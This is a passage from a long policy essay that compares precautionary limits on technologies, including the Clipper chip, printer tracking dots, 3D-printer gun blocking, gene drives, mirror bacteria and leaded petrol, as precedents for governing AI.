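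In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, introduced a safety framework with "AI Safety Levels" that it said were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels. A more dangerous model would require stronger safeguards, just as a more dangerous germ requires a more secure laboratory.

The AI levels resemble the 1976 rules more than the modern laboratory levels. A biologist who wants to study Ebola can look up how dangerous it is, but an AI developer has to estimate the danger of something new, as Berg and his colleagues did. However, Anthropic wrote its levels for itself, while NIH wrote the 1976 rules for researchers whose funding it could cut off. The biologists were also trying to keep their bacteria inside the laboratory, whereas an AI company usually wants its model to reach millions of users.

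## Encryption chips, copiers and printers: limits built into the device

Roy Curtiss weakened his bacterium so that it would die outside the laboratory even if a technician was careless. Engineers can similarly give a machine a built-in constraint that works whatever the owner wants. In 1993 the US government tried to get such a feature into encrypted telephones, but gave up within a few years. Makers of colour copiers began adding anti-counterfeiting features in the 1980s, and colour printers still have them. New York and California have now passed laws that could require 3D printers to block the printing of guns.

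### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. By late 1992 American officials feared that criminals would soon buy telephones whose encryption made wiretaps useless. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the Clinton administration saw three choices: do nothing, promote weak encryption that would leave businesses exposed, or promote strong encryption with a spare key for the police. It chose the third, and in April 1993 the White House (1993) announced the Clipper chip, which would go into fairly cheap devices that people could attach to an ordinary telephone.

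The chip used a secret encryption method called Skipjack, whose keys were 80 binary digits, or bits, long, compared with 56 for the government's existing standard. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so Skipjack had 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, times as many for an eavesdropper to try.

The government called its plan for the spare keys "key escrow", after the practice of leaving a valuable document with a trusted third party. It worked like this:

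1. The factory gave each chip a serial number and a permanent key of its own. It split a copy of that key into two parts and sent one to an office in the Commerce Department and the other to an office in the Treasury.
2. Each call had its own temporary key, which scrambled the conversation. The chip locked a copy of this temporary key with its permanent key and sent it along with the call, together with the serial number.
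3. Police who were tapping the line could read the serial number. They took it to both offices with their court order.
4. The offices released the two parts. The police combined them, unlocked the temporary key and listened. One chip's key was enough to hear both sides.

Neither part of the key was useful alone. In a simplified version with two-digit numbers, if the key is 52, one office might hold a random number, 87, and the other would hold 65. Adding them gives 152, and dropping the hundreds gives 52. An official who knew only the 87 would learn nothing about the key, because all 100 possible keys would still fit. A corrupt official would have needed an accomplice in another department to misuse the system.

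However, the chip's key never changed, and anyone who had both parts of it could decrypt every call to and from that telephone. A court order covers a limited period, but once the police had the key, only their procedures and equipment could stop them from listening after the order expired.

### Why so few people bought it

Using the chip was voluntary, even for federal agencies. Lawyers at the Congressional Research Service advised that the government would need new legislation to require it outside federal computer systems. The administration hoped the chip would become popular enough to shrink the market for encryption without spare keys. After government lobbying, AT&T redesigned its new secure telephone device around the chip, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023). In 1995, officials proposed letting companies export stronger encryption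 software if they deposited the keys with approved agents.

Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, fought the plan. According to the Crypto Museum, the EFF argued that the plan would be illegal and ineffective, since criminals would not use the chip. In a Time/CNN poll in March 1994, 80 percent of Americans opposed it. Skipjack's secrecy was another problem, because independent researchers could not check the method. The government let a few outside experts with security clearances examine it. They found no shortcut for breaking it, but their time and resources were limited. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the chip's monitoring feature.

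Supporters reasonably argued that Clipper would make calls more private than unencrypted ones, and the National Research Council acknowledged this. Most telephone calls had no encryption, and an eavesdropper could listen by attaching clips to the wires in an apartment building's basement. But anyone shopping for an encrypted telephone would compare a Clipper model with other encrypted telephones, which had no spare key.

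By early 1996, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure devices in four versions, two of which had no Clipper chip. The version with only the Clipper chip went mainly to the US government. AT&T did not hide its use of the chip, but it did not feature the chip in its product literature, and customers had to know to ask about it. Meanwhile, programmers released strong encryption software to the public, believing that the government could not stop people from using it.

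The proposal was dead by 1996, according to a retrospective by the EFF. The government kept pursuing the idea under the name "key recovery", mainly by offering easier exports to companies that promised to build it into their products. In May 1997 Hal Abelson and ten other cryptographers and computer scientists responded with *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They argued that the government wanted much more than an ordinary business did. A company might want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee left or lost a password, but it has little use for a spare key to a telephone call, because the callers can just call again. The government also wanted fast access to nearly all encrypted data and communications without the user's knowledge.

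A system on that scale would have had to serve millions of users and a huge number of police forces. Abelson and his colleagues thought it would be expensive and insecure, since every store of keys would attract thieves and anyone with access could make a mistake or take a bribe. These were predictions, because nobody had built such a system. Still, the government was asking people to accept extra risk and expense for a feature most of them did not want.

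Historians disagree about what ended the policy. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, court challenges, opposition in Congress and companies' fears for their foreign sales, and notes that earlier research had done little to weigh them. Pednekar-Magal and Shields, two scholars it cites, emphasise Congress, which was considering a bill that would have ended the policy if the White House had not. That may explain why the government gave up on key recovery, but it is less convincing for the chip, which had already failed to attract private buyers. In January 2000 the government dropped most of its limits on exporting encryption.

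### Copiers, banknotes and yellow dots

Governments worried that colour copiers could make passable banknotes. Peter Crean, a researcher at Xerox, told PC World in 2004 that the company had developed a hidden code about twenty years earlier because several countries were uneasy about letting it sell its machines. Other makers added their own codes. A typical colour laser printer covers each page with tiny yellow dots that are almost invisible on white paper. In 2005, researchers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) decoded the dots from one Xerox model and found that they recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Investigators with a forged note could use the serial number to ask the manufacturer who had bought the machine.

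The dots help the police after a crime, but copiers can also block attempts to copy banknotes. Many central banks print a pattern of small rings on their notes, often disguised as part of the design, and a copier that detects the pattern will not make a usable copy. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed the rings in 2002 while experimenting with a copier and the new euro notes. He named the pattern the EURion constellation because it reminded him of Orion.

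In January 2004 Adobe acknowledged that the latest version of its image editor, Photoshop, contained a banknote detector, after customers complained that it would not open their pictures of money. A group of central banks had developed the detector and supplied it to software and equipment makers, who adopted it voluntarily. The group says its system cannot track what people do on their computers.

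Central banks and police agencies got these features by private agreement, without having to convince a legislature that they were necessary or show a court that they were fair. The public learned about them years later from researchers and customers. If officials had announced the dots in the 1980s, some buyers would probably have objected, though they would have had few other colour machines to choose from.

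The detector and the dots raise different concerns. The detector acts only when somebody tries to copy a banknote, but it can block legal copies, since American law allows one-sided colour pictures of banknotes if they are much smaller or larger than the real thing. The dots go onto every page, including an anonymous political leaflet or a whistleblower's evidence. In 2004 Dutch police reportedly used printer codes to pursue a gang forging train tickets. The European Commission said in 2008 that identifying people through such codes might violate their right to privacy. In 2017 outside experts spotted the dots on a leaked American intelligence report, but the FBI said it found the leaker through workplace records of who had printed the report.

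There is little evidence that these features reduced counterfeiting. According to the US Secret Service, notes made with digital equipment rose from less than 1 percent of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 to about 40 percent in 2002. The early controls on copiers did not prevent that shift, which came as ordinary people bought cheap scanners and inkjet printers. Canada's counterfeiting rate fell by more than 90 percent in the decade after 2004, but the Bank of Canada was also introducing notes that were much harder to imitate. The detectors probably deter casual counterfeiters more than professional gangs. Nobody seems to have separated their effect from that of better banknotes and police work.

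### 3D printers that would refuse to make guns

A 3D printer builds an object by adding thin layers of material, usually plastic, according to a digital design. People can use one to make gun parts from designs they find online. The resulting "ghost guns" have no serial numbers, so the police cannot easily trace them.

American agencies recovered about 1,600 privately made guns linked to crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to a federal report described in the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026). The report did not count how many were 3D-printed. Law enforcement officials say guns assembled from mail-order kits are far more common than printed ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026). But printed guns have already been used in serious crimes. Police believe the killer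 of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York in 2024 probably used one.

New York and California want 3D printers to check each design before printing it. Software would compare the design with a library of gun designs and block it if it is too similar.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 27 May 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
| Machines covered | 3D printers, and machines that carve objects from a digital design | 3D printers |
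| Who sets the standard | A state agency, advised by a working group of experts | The state Department of Justice, once ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a standard |
| Exemptions | Licensed gunsmiths, with the attorney general's written permission | Printers used only to make entertainment props; the department may add others |
| If blocking proves impractical | No rules until the working group finds it feasible | No rules unless ASTM's standard shows it is feasible |
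| When the sales ban starts | One year after the state issues rules | One year after the department issues rules |

Neither ban is in force. New York's law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, gives the working group a year to make its recommendations and the agency nine more months to write rules. The ban starts a year after that, so New York's requirement is unlikely to apply before 2029. The New York State Senate's *Section 396-EEEE* (2026) lets the attorney general go to court to stop sales of printers without the technology, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue.

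California could take longer. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the Department of Justice must start checking for an ASTM standard by July 2027 and then has up to 24 months to act on one. If ASTM published in June 2029 and the department used all its time, the ban would begin in mid-2032. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never take effect. Printers that people already own are exempt (Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*). Lawmakers in Washington and Colorado have also proposed blocking requirements, but neither state had one by early October 2026.

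California's bill was much stricter in June. The version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) required printer makers to certify each model, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It also criminalised disabling the blocking software to make guns. Legislators removed all of this before the governor signed the bill, although the department may still introduce self-certification. They also removed an exemption for printers sold only to industrial customers, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026).

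The bill's sponsor, Everytown for Gun Safety, argued that the technology already existed and that blocking a gun from being printed is better than arresting someone afterwards. It cited recent cases, including that of a San Jose teenager caught with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. A block might well stop a teenager who is following somebody else's instructions.

Critics doubt that it would stop anyone more determined. In April, before New York's proposal passed, the EFF objected that people could alter designs to avoid detection or build their own printers from widely available parts. It also argued that countless shapes can function as a gun part, whereas a banknote has one exact design. The California Rifle & Pistol Association added that criminals could buy printers in other states, while hobbyists and small businesses paid higher prices.

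False alarms may be an even bigger problem, because nearly everything people print is harmless. Suppose that one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and that the software catches 99 percent of gun parts and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else. Out of a million jobs, 100 would be gun parts, and the software would block 99 of them. It would also block 9,999 of the 999,900 lawful jobs, or about 100 lawful objects for every gun part blocked. These figures are invented, but any detector for a rare object has this problem. Loosening the match would catch more altered gun designs but also block more brackets and toy parts.

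Critics also worry about surveillance and free speech. Software that inspects every design could expose private work, especially if a printer has to send the file to a remote computer, and the state could later add other forbidden objects to the library. The California Senate Judiciary Committee saw little conflict with the right to bear arms, because the bill regulated machines rather than guns, but it was less sure about free speech. A federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that code for printing guns is protected only if it expresses ideas, but courts have disagreed for decades about when code counts as speech.

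While the technical standards for these laws are pending, California officials are suing suppliers of materials and designs for printed guns. San Diego County has sued Polymaker, which makes plastic for 3D printers, accusing it of marketing the plastic for making illegal guns. San Francisco and the state have sued an online library of gun designs.

### Why some limits last

| | What the ordinary user gives up | What people can use instead | Who makes the product | What the feature has to recognise |
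|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Some of the privacy they paid for | Free software, or the same device without the chip | Anyone who can write encryption software | Nothing; it keeps every call open to the police |
| Banknote detection | Copies of banknotes, including a few lawful ones | Older equipment or a printing press | A few large companies | A mark that the central bank chose |
| Tracking dots | Anonymity, usually without knowing it | Most black-and-white printers | A few large companies | Nothing; they go on every page |
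| Gun blocking | Some lawful prints, and perhaps some privacy | Existing or homemade printers, or gun kits | Many companies and hobbyists | A wide range of shapes |

Clipper failed mostly because it made the product worse at what customers bought it for. A copier that won't copy banknotes copies everything else just as well, so almost nobody has a reason to look for a different one. The tracking dots take more away from the user, but most people never see them, and buyers cannot easily find a colour laser printer without them.

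The number of makers also matters. Central banks could get most of the copier industry to cooperate by persuading a few companies, which needed governments to accept their machines, but no government could persuade everyone who might write an encryption program. Vermeer compared several technologies and found that physical equipment is much easier to control than software and knowledge. He urges caution about using encryption as a model for governing AI.

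Banknote detectors benefited most from having a narrowly defined target. Central banks issue the notes and can print a mark on every one for machines to detect. People who design illegal guns have no reason to mark their files, so the blocking software has to classify shapes. An AI company's safeguards similarly have to classify requests that nobody listed in advance. New York's working group will have to decide how many lawful prints it is willing to block.

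## Gene drives and mirror bacteria: limits proposed before anything was released

Nobody can recall a gene that is spreading by itself through wild mosquitoes. Partly for this reason, biologists proposed limits on modern gene drives and mirror bacteria before anyone had built either.

### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals carry two copies of each gene and pass on one at random, so a new gene on one chromosome reaches about half the offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that raises this share by copying itself onto the matching chromosome. It makes an enzyme that cuts that chromosome where the drive is missing. The cell repairs the cut using the chromosome that carries the drive as a template, which copies the drive into the gap. If this happens in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, nearly all offspring inherit the drive.

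In the ideal case, animals mate at random, copying never fails and the drive does its carriers no harm. If *q* is the drive's share of all copies of the gene, its share in the next generation is:

*q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q) = 2q − q²*

The first term covers animals that inherited the drive from both parents. The second covers those that inherited it from one parent and then copied it onto the other chromosome. A drive that starts at 1 percent spreads like this:

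| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gene copies | 1% | 4% | 15% | 27% | 47% | 72% | 92% |

An ordinary harmless gene would stay at about 1 percent. Real drives are slower. In *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues (2014) expected a drive to need several dozen generations to reach a whole population, which is quick for insects but very slow for people. They calculated that a century after the birth of someone carrying a drive, the drive would be only four times as common as an ordinary genetic change. Gene drives do not work in bacteria or viruses, because these do not reproduce sexually.

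Copying also fails sometimes. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) reports that it worked more than 99 percent of the time in yeast but only 37 to 95 percent in fruit flies. After a failure, the cell may join the cut ends imperfectly and leave a resistant sequence, which the enzyme no longer recognises. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in models based on laboratory data, this resistance stopped drives from reaching every animal in a large population, but even the least effective drives were still likely to spread widely. Some scientists had hoped that resistance would keep an escaped drive from spreading far.

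### Publishing the method and its hazards together

Austin Burt, a British geneticist, proposed in 2003 to build drives of this kind with natural enzymes that cut DNA. Researchers then struggled for a decade to make those enzymes cut new DNA sequences. The gene-editing tool CRISPR solved this problem because its enzyme, Cas9, cuts almost any sequence that matches a short piece of RNA supplied by the researcher.

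Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues at Harvard saw that this could make drives practical in many species. In July 2014, after consulting experts in other fields and worried environmental groups, they published the method and its hazards in the same paper. They published before the drives' "realization in the laboratory" because they wanted the public to discuss the technology while it was still theoretical.

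The paper also gave other laboratories a clearer idea of how to build a drive. This probably added little to the danger, since Burt's design had been public for years and many laboratories already used Cas9. Withholding the paper would have kept the public uninformed for longer than the specialists.

Esvelt and colleagues recommended two forms of containment. Researchers could work where an escaped animal would find no mates, such as a cold country for tropical mosquitoes, or build a drive that cuts only an artificial sequence found in their own laboratory animals. Esvelt's group also advised anyone building a drive that could spread in the wild to build a "reversal drive" as well, which would spread through the population after the first and overwrite its changes. But a reversal drive would leave the Cas9 gene behind and could not undo any damage done to the ecosystem in the meantime.

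Early in 2015 a laboratory in San Diego reported a working gene drive in fruit flies. That summer Omar Akbari and colleagues from competing groups, including Burt, Esvelt and the San Diego researchers, published agreed laboratory safeguards in *Science*. They advised using more than one strict form of confinement wherever possible. Like the biologists who observed the pause before Asilomar, they could not punish anyone who refused to cooperate.

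The advice had some effect. *Assessment of a Split Homing Based Gene Drive for Efficient Knockout* describes a later San Diego project that kept full drives in a high-security insectary and less dangerous designs in an ordinary one. The safeguards also do not seem to make the research less useful. Champer, Chung and colleagues (2019) found in *Molecular safeguarding of CRISPR gene drive experiments* that two safer designs performed much like standard drives in fruit flies.

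### Drives designed to run out

In a split drive, one of those safer designs, researchers put an essential part, usually the Cas9 gene, on a different chromosome, where the drive doesn't copy it. The rest of the drive can copy itself only in animals that also inherit Cas9, and Cas9 passes to just half of the offspring.

A daisy-chain drive extends the idea. In a version with three elements, C makes B copy itself, and B does the same for A, which carries the useful gene. Nothing copies C, so natural selection gradually removes it if it harms its carriers even slightly. B then stops spreading, and later A does too.

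A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose someone releases one animal with two copies of every element. Suppose also that each carrier mates with a wild animal and leaves two surviving offspring, that copying never fails, and that the elements do no harm.

| Design | Average number of carriers of the useful gene in the tenth generation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gene | 2 |
| Split drive | 20 |
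| Daisy chain with three elements | 92 |
| Standard drive | 1,024 |

Noble and colleagues used a more realistic computer model to compare a daisy chain with a standard drive. They simulated five populations in a row, with about 1 percent of genes moving between neighbours in each generation, and released the drive in the first. The standard drive took over all five. The daisy chain nearly took over the first population, reached about 80 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third, and barely spread to the last two. It was clearly easier to contain, but it still spread well beyond the population where it was released. It spread less far when fewer animals migrated, so it might suit an island better than one village among many.

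The main argument for local drives is that they need the consent of fewer people, who are also more likely to have met the researchers. Nobody can opt out of a change to the mosquitoes around them, and a standard drive may cross borders, so every affected country would have to agree. Noble and colleagues warned that disagreements between countries could delay a project indefinitely.

### Target Malaria's approach in steps

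Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and the University of Oxford, wants to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa. It planned to begin with sterile modified males, then try males that produce mostly sons, which do not bite. It would test a gene drive only after those two stages.

Researchers first released genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa on 1 July 2019, in the village of Bana in Burkina Faso, according to *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. They released 14,850 males marked with coloured dust. Some were modified and sterile, and the rest were their unmodified brothers. Over the next 20 days the researchers recaptured 527 males, including 145 modified ones. Yao, Millogo and colleagues (2022), in *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced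 fitness and dispersal*, estimated that modified males had a 68 percent chance of surviving each day, compared with 84 percent for their brothers. These rates give average lifespans of about three days for the modified males and six for the others. None of the roughly 1,090 mosquitoes the team tested over the following seven months carried the modification.

That result was reassuring but expected, because sterile males cannot pass on a gene. The team learned from the release how modified mosquitoes live and move, and regulators and villagers gained practice with a low-risk product. The release could not show how a drive would behave. The last step is much bigger than the earlier ones, because a working drive is supposed to stay and spread. Noble and colleagues doubted that anyone could safely contain a field trial of a standard drive.

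For now, the consortium tests its drives in cages. One drive disrupts a gene that females need to produce eggs. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that this drive controlled mosquito populations for a year in large cages meant to imitate natural conditions. A wild population contains far more mosquitoes than any cage, so resistance to the drive has many more chances to appear.

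UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions* reports that nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, and that Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030. No engineered drive is known to have been released in any other wild species. Health programmes have released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that also spreads by favouring its own inheritance, but it occurs naturally.

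### Burkina Faso's halt and the 2025 vote

In July 2025 Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies approved the second step, a release of modified male mosquitoes that father mostly sons and carry no gene drive. An ethics committee and the villages concerned also agreed. The team released a small number on 11 August. A week later the government told it to suspend all work, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that the project was over, according to Target Malaria. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reported that officials sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes and said they would destroy the remaining samples.

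Burkina Faso's authorities cited biosafety risks, limited benefits and scientific sovereignty when they halted the malaria project. A local coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*, reported that a disinformation campaign had led to a government raid on the laboratory. Politics probably also played a part. The project received money from the Gates Foundation, and AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) described it as the latest non-governmental organisation to come under pressure from the country's military rulers.

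The halt shows that a government could stop the programme immediately, as many safeguards are meant to allow. But it did so weeks after its own experts had given their approval, and nobody had reported any harm from the mosquitoes. The government halted the project despite its thirteen years of local work and full set of permits.

That October, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) voted on a broader proposal at its congress in Abu Dhabi. IUCN has more than 1,500 members, including governments, public agencies and campaign groups. The proposal, Motion 133, was for a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), a revised draft of the motion, specifically mentioned gene drives.

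IUCN members narrowly rejected the moratorium motion on 15 October, according to IISD's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetic engineering, put the margin at one vote. The day before, members had adopted a policy on the use of synthetic biology in conservation, with 88 percent in favour according to *Innovation wins* by Revive & Restore, which supports such uses. The IUCN cannot bind governments, so a moratorium would have worked mainly by making a release harder to defend.

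### The deaths that caution might cause

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, or nearly 1,700 a day, most of them in Africa. Supporters of gene drives argue that anyone who asks for more time should take these deaths into account. Existing methods are also becoming less effective. Yao and colleagues describe mosquitoes that resist the main insecticides and parasites that resist drugs. Some mosquitoes now bite outdoors, where bed nets don't protect people.

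The cost of delay depends on whether a drive would work. Suppose it had a 20 percent chance of halving malaria deaths. Each year of delay would then cost an average of 61,000 lives:

*0.2 × 0.5 × 610,000 = 61,000*

The 20 percent and the halving are invented, but even much more pessimistic guesses give thousands of deaths a year. Peltzman made the same complaint about drug regulation, but far more lives are at stake here.

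Advocates of caution reply that people can end a delay whenever they choose, whereas a released drive might be permanent. A reversal drive is untested, and using one would mean another release. Those who favour caution also fear that a careless trial could turn the public against the technology for much longer than a careful trial would take. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's public health agency, told journalists that African countries should assess the evidence themselves and make the final decision. He also wanted to know who would pay for any harm and who could stop a release.

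There is a good case for some caution, because those questions need answers before a release and researchers can work on them while they improve the drives. Much of the delay so far has been technical. But once a drive is ready for the field, malaria deaths become a stronger argument against waiting. A moratorium with no plan for gathering evidence would then be very hard to justify to the parents of children in malarial regions.

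### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life almost always uses just one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell with all of these molecules reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe, and published a 299-page technical report with the article. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the scientists thought the ability to make such bacteria was at least ten years away and would require major technical advances and a great deal of money. Several of the scientists had once considered mirror organisms a worthwhile long-term goal but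 changed their minds after studying the risks.

Their argument depends on living things recognising molecules by shape. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but cannot digest it. Similarly, the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to detect or break down a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack it either. Most food would have the wrong handedness for it, but some simple nutrients have no handedness and could keep it alive. If it escaped, it might therefore cause severe infections and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

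All of this is inference from ordinary biology, since no mirror bacterium exists to study. British government advisers pointed out that its reversed structure might also make it worse at infecting normal cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news. Scientists can test parts of the argument by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, but a complete test would require building the organism, which the group wants to prevent.

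Restricting mirror bacteria would do much less harm than restricting gene drives against malaria. No one's life depends on developing mirror bacteria, and the scientists do not want to ban mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. It is difficult, however, to decide which useful chemistry to restrict. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make such drugs more cheaply, but it would also be a large step toward a mirror cell.

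The 2024 group asked funders not to support work aimed at making mirror bacteria. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told *Nature* in 2025 that nearly everyone agreed that creating mirror life was "a very, very bad idea". Even so, Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving harder than it sounds. Cara (2026) describes scientists pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*

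Most of the activity in 2026 has been advice. kz24.news reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned of possible catastrophe. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life. Specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem, but none of these groups can forbid an experiment.

Governments and funders could still do a lot with ordinary tools. They could refuse grants for work aimed at mirror cells and require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check suspicious orders, as The Straits Times recommends. These controls would probably work best while the research is expensive and few laboratories can attempt it.

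## Leaded petrol, cars, chemicals and social media: sold first, restrained later

Biologists proposed limits on mirror bacteria years before anyone could make them, but leaded petrol, cars, most industrial chemicals and social media all reached the public with few or no safeguards. Governments restricted them after years or decades of harm.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped "knock", the uneven burning that limits an engine's power. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. According to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), scientists at several universities warned GM before it sold the additive. One called it "a creeping and malicious poison".

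The US Public Health Service also received a warning in October 1922, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark told it that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, the director of the division that could have tested this declined because the work might take a year and ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He suggested relying on the industry's data. When the Surgeon General, who headed the Service, asked about the danger, GM's Thomas Midgley replied that the company had done no experiments but expected the average street to be almost free of lead. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

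GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. By August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up to sell the additive, had asked for the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication, and the Bureau agreed.

That October, workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began hallucinating and became violent. Of the 49 men in the unit, five died within days and 35 were severely poisoned. Others had already died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey, but few outsiders had connected the deaths. The day after the fifth refinery worker died, the Bureau of Mines announced that the exhaust posed little danger to the public. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the petrol anyway.

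Ethyl stopped distributing the additive on 5 May 1925, after about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol had reached drivers. At a conference the Surgeon General held in Washington two weeks later, a Standard Oil executive called the additive an apparent "gift of God" that would save petroleum, and the companies said they had no good substitute. Kovarik found that GM's own researchers had studied several, including ethyl alcohol, which prevented knock just as well when it made up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel.

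Nobody at the conference could ban leaded petrol. In the published proceedings, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson pointed out that the Surgeon General could neither permit nor ban it, and could not even spend money investigating it without an act of Congress. He said the law would have covered petrol if it were a food. Henderson thought the companies should have to prove their product harmless, but most of the public health officials wanted proof of harm before any ban.

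### The study that let sales resume

The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts and insisted that their investigation use only public money. The experts were to report by January 1926 if possible, so they looked for people who had already used leaded petrol and found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, Ohio. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) reports that doctors examined 252 men in October and November 1925, spending a little over an hour on each. Seventy-seven drove cars on leaded petrol, and 57 handled it in garages, filling stations and trucks. The rest were similar workers who used ordinary petrol, and men from two factories with a known lead hazard.

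The 1925 study was careful for its time. Only the doctor who took each man's work history knew which group he was in. Without knowing his group, the other doctors examined him, and laboratory staff counted his damaged red blood cells and measured the lead in his stools.

The drivers who used leaded petrol had no more lead in their stools than those who used ordinary petrol. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had somewhat more lead in their stools and more damaged blood cells than those who did not, but far less lead and far fewer damaged cells than the factory workers. None of the 134 men in the two leaded-petrol groups showed clear signs of lead poisoning. Sales resumed after the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that suitable regulations controlled the petrol's sale and use.

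Like a drug trial, a study of that size could easily have missed a serious problem. With no illness among 134 people, the true rate could still have been about 2 percent. The men had used the petrol for about two years, too short a time to reveal slow damage. The committee examined no women or children. Perhaps most important, leaded petrol had never made up more than 5 percent of sales in either city, so the streets had far less lead from exhaust than those of a country where nearly every car burned it.

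The committee's own report warned that widespread use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us" and that small amounts of lead stored in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. It urged Congress to pay for further research. The Service also drafted rules for the states, capping the amount of lead in petrol and requiring medical checks for workers who made the additive.

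Congress did not fund the research, and Ethyl paid for it instead. Ethyl's medical director, Robert Kehoe, argued that some lead in the body was natural and that it did no harm below a threshold. His laboratory dominated the subject for about forty years. The profession's leading journal had already helped the industry in 1925 by running an unsigned editorial that referred to "complete safety". Rosner (2026) recalls finding, decades later, that the editorial's author was an undisclosed consultant to the manufacturers.

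The main challenge came from outside Kehoe's field. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had struggled to keep stray lead out of his measurements of the Earth's age, reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school.

Even then, lead began to leave petrol partly because it ruined catalytic converters, the exhaust devices that car makers adopted to meet new limits on other pollutants. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act without proof of actual harm. The United States banned the last leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. The average lead level in young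 American children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 in 1996, although less lead in paint and food cans also contributed.

The 1925 pause stopped nearly all US sales of leaded petrol for about nine months and produced an honest, publicly funded study. It probably helped refinery workers, because the companies made their plants safer, but it did almost nothing for the public. The committee had only months to assess a poison that acts over years, and it had no way to make the permission temporary. Once sales resumed, critics had to prove harm while the seller paid for nearly all the research.

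### Cars

Americans had been buying cars for about seventy years when Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. By then, road accidents had killed well over a million of them. States licensed drivers and required working brakes and lights, but the federal government had little control over how companies designed cars.

For much of that time, safety campaigns had concentrated on careless drivers. In the 1950s doctors and engineers studied crash injuries and showed that many people died because of the car's design, for instance when a rigid steering column struck the driver's chest. Ralph Nader made this case to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). GM had private detectives investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate committee. A few months later both houses passed the bill with no votes against.

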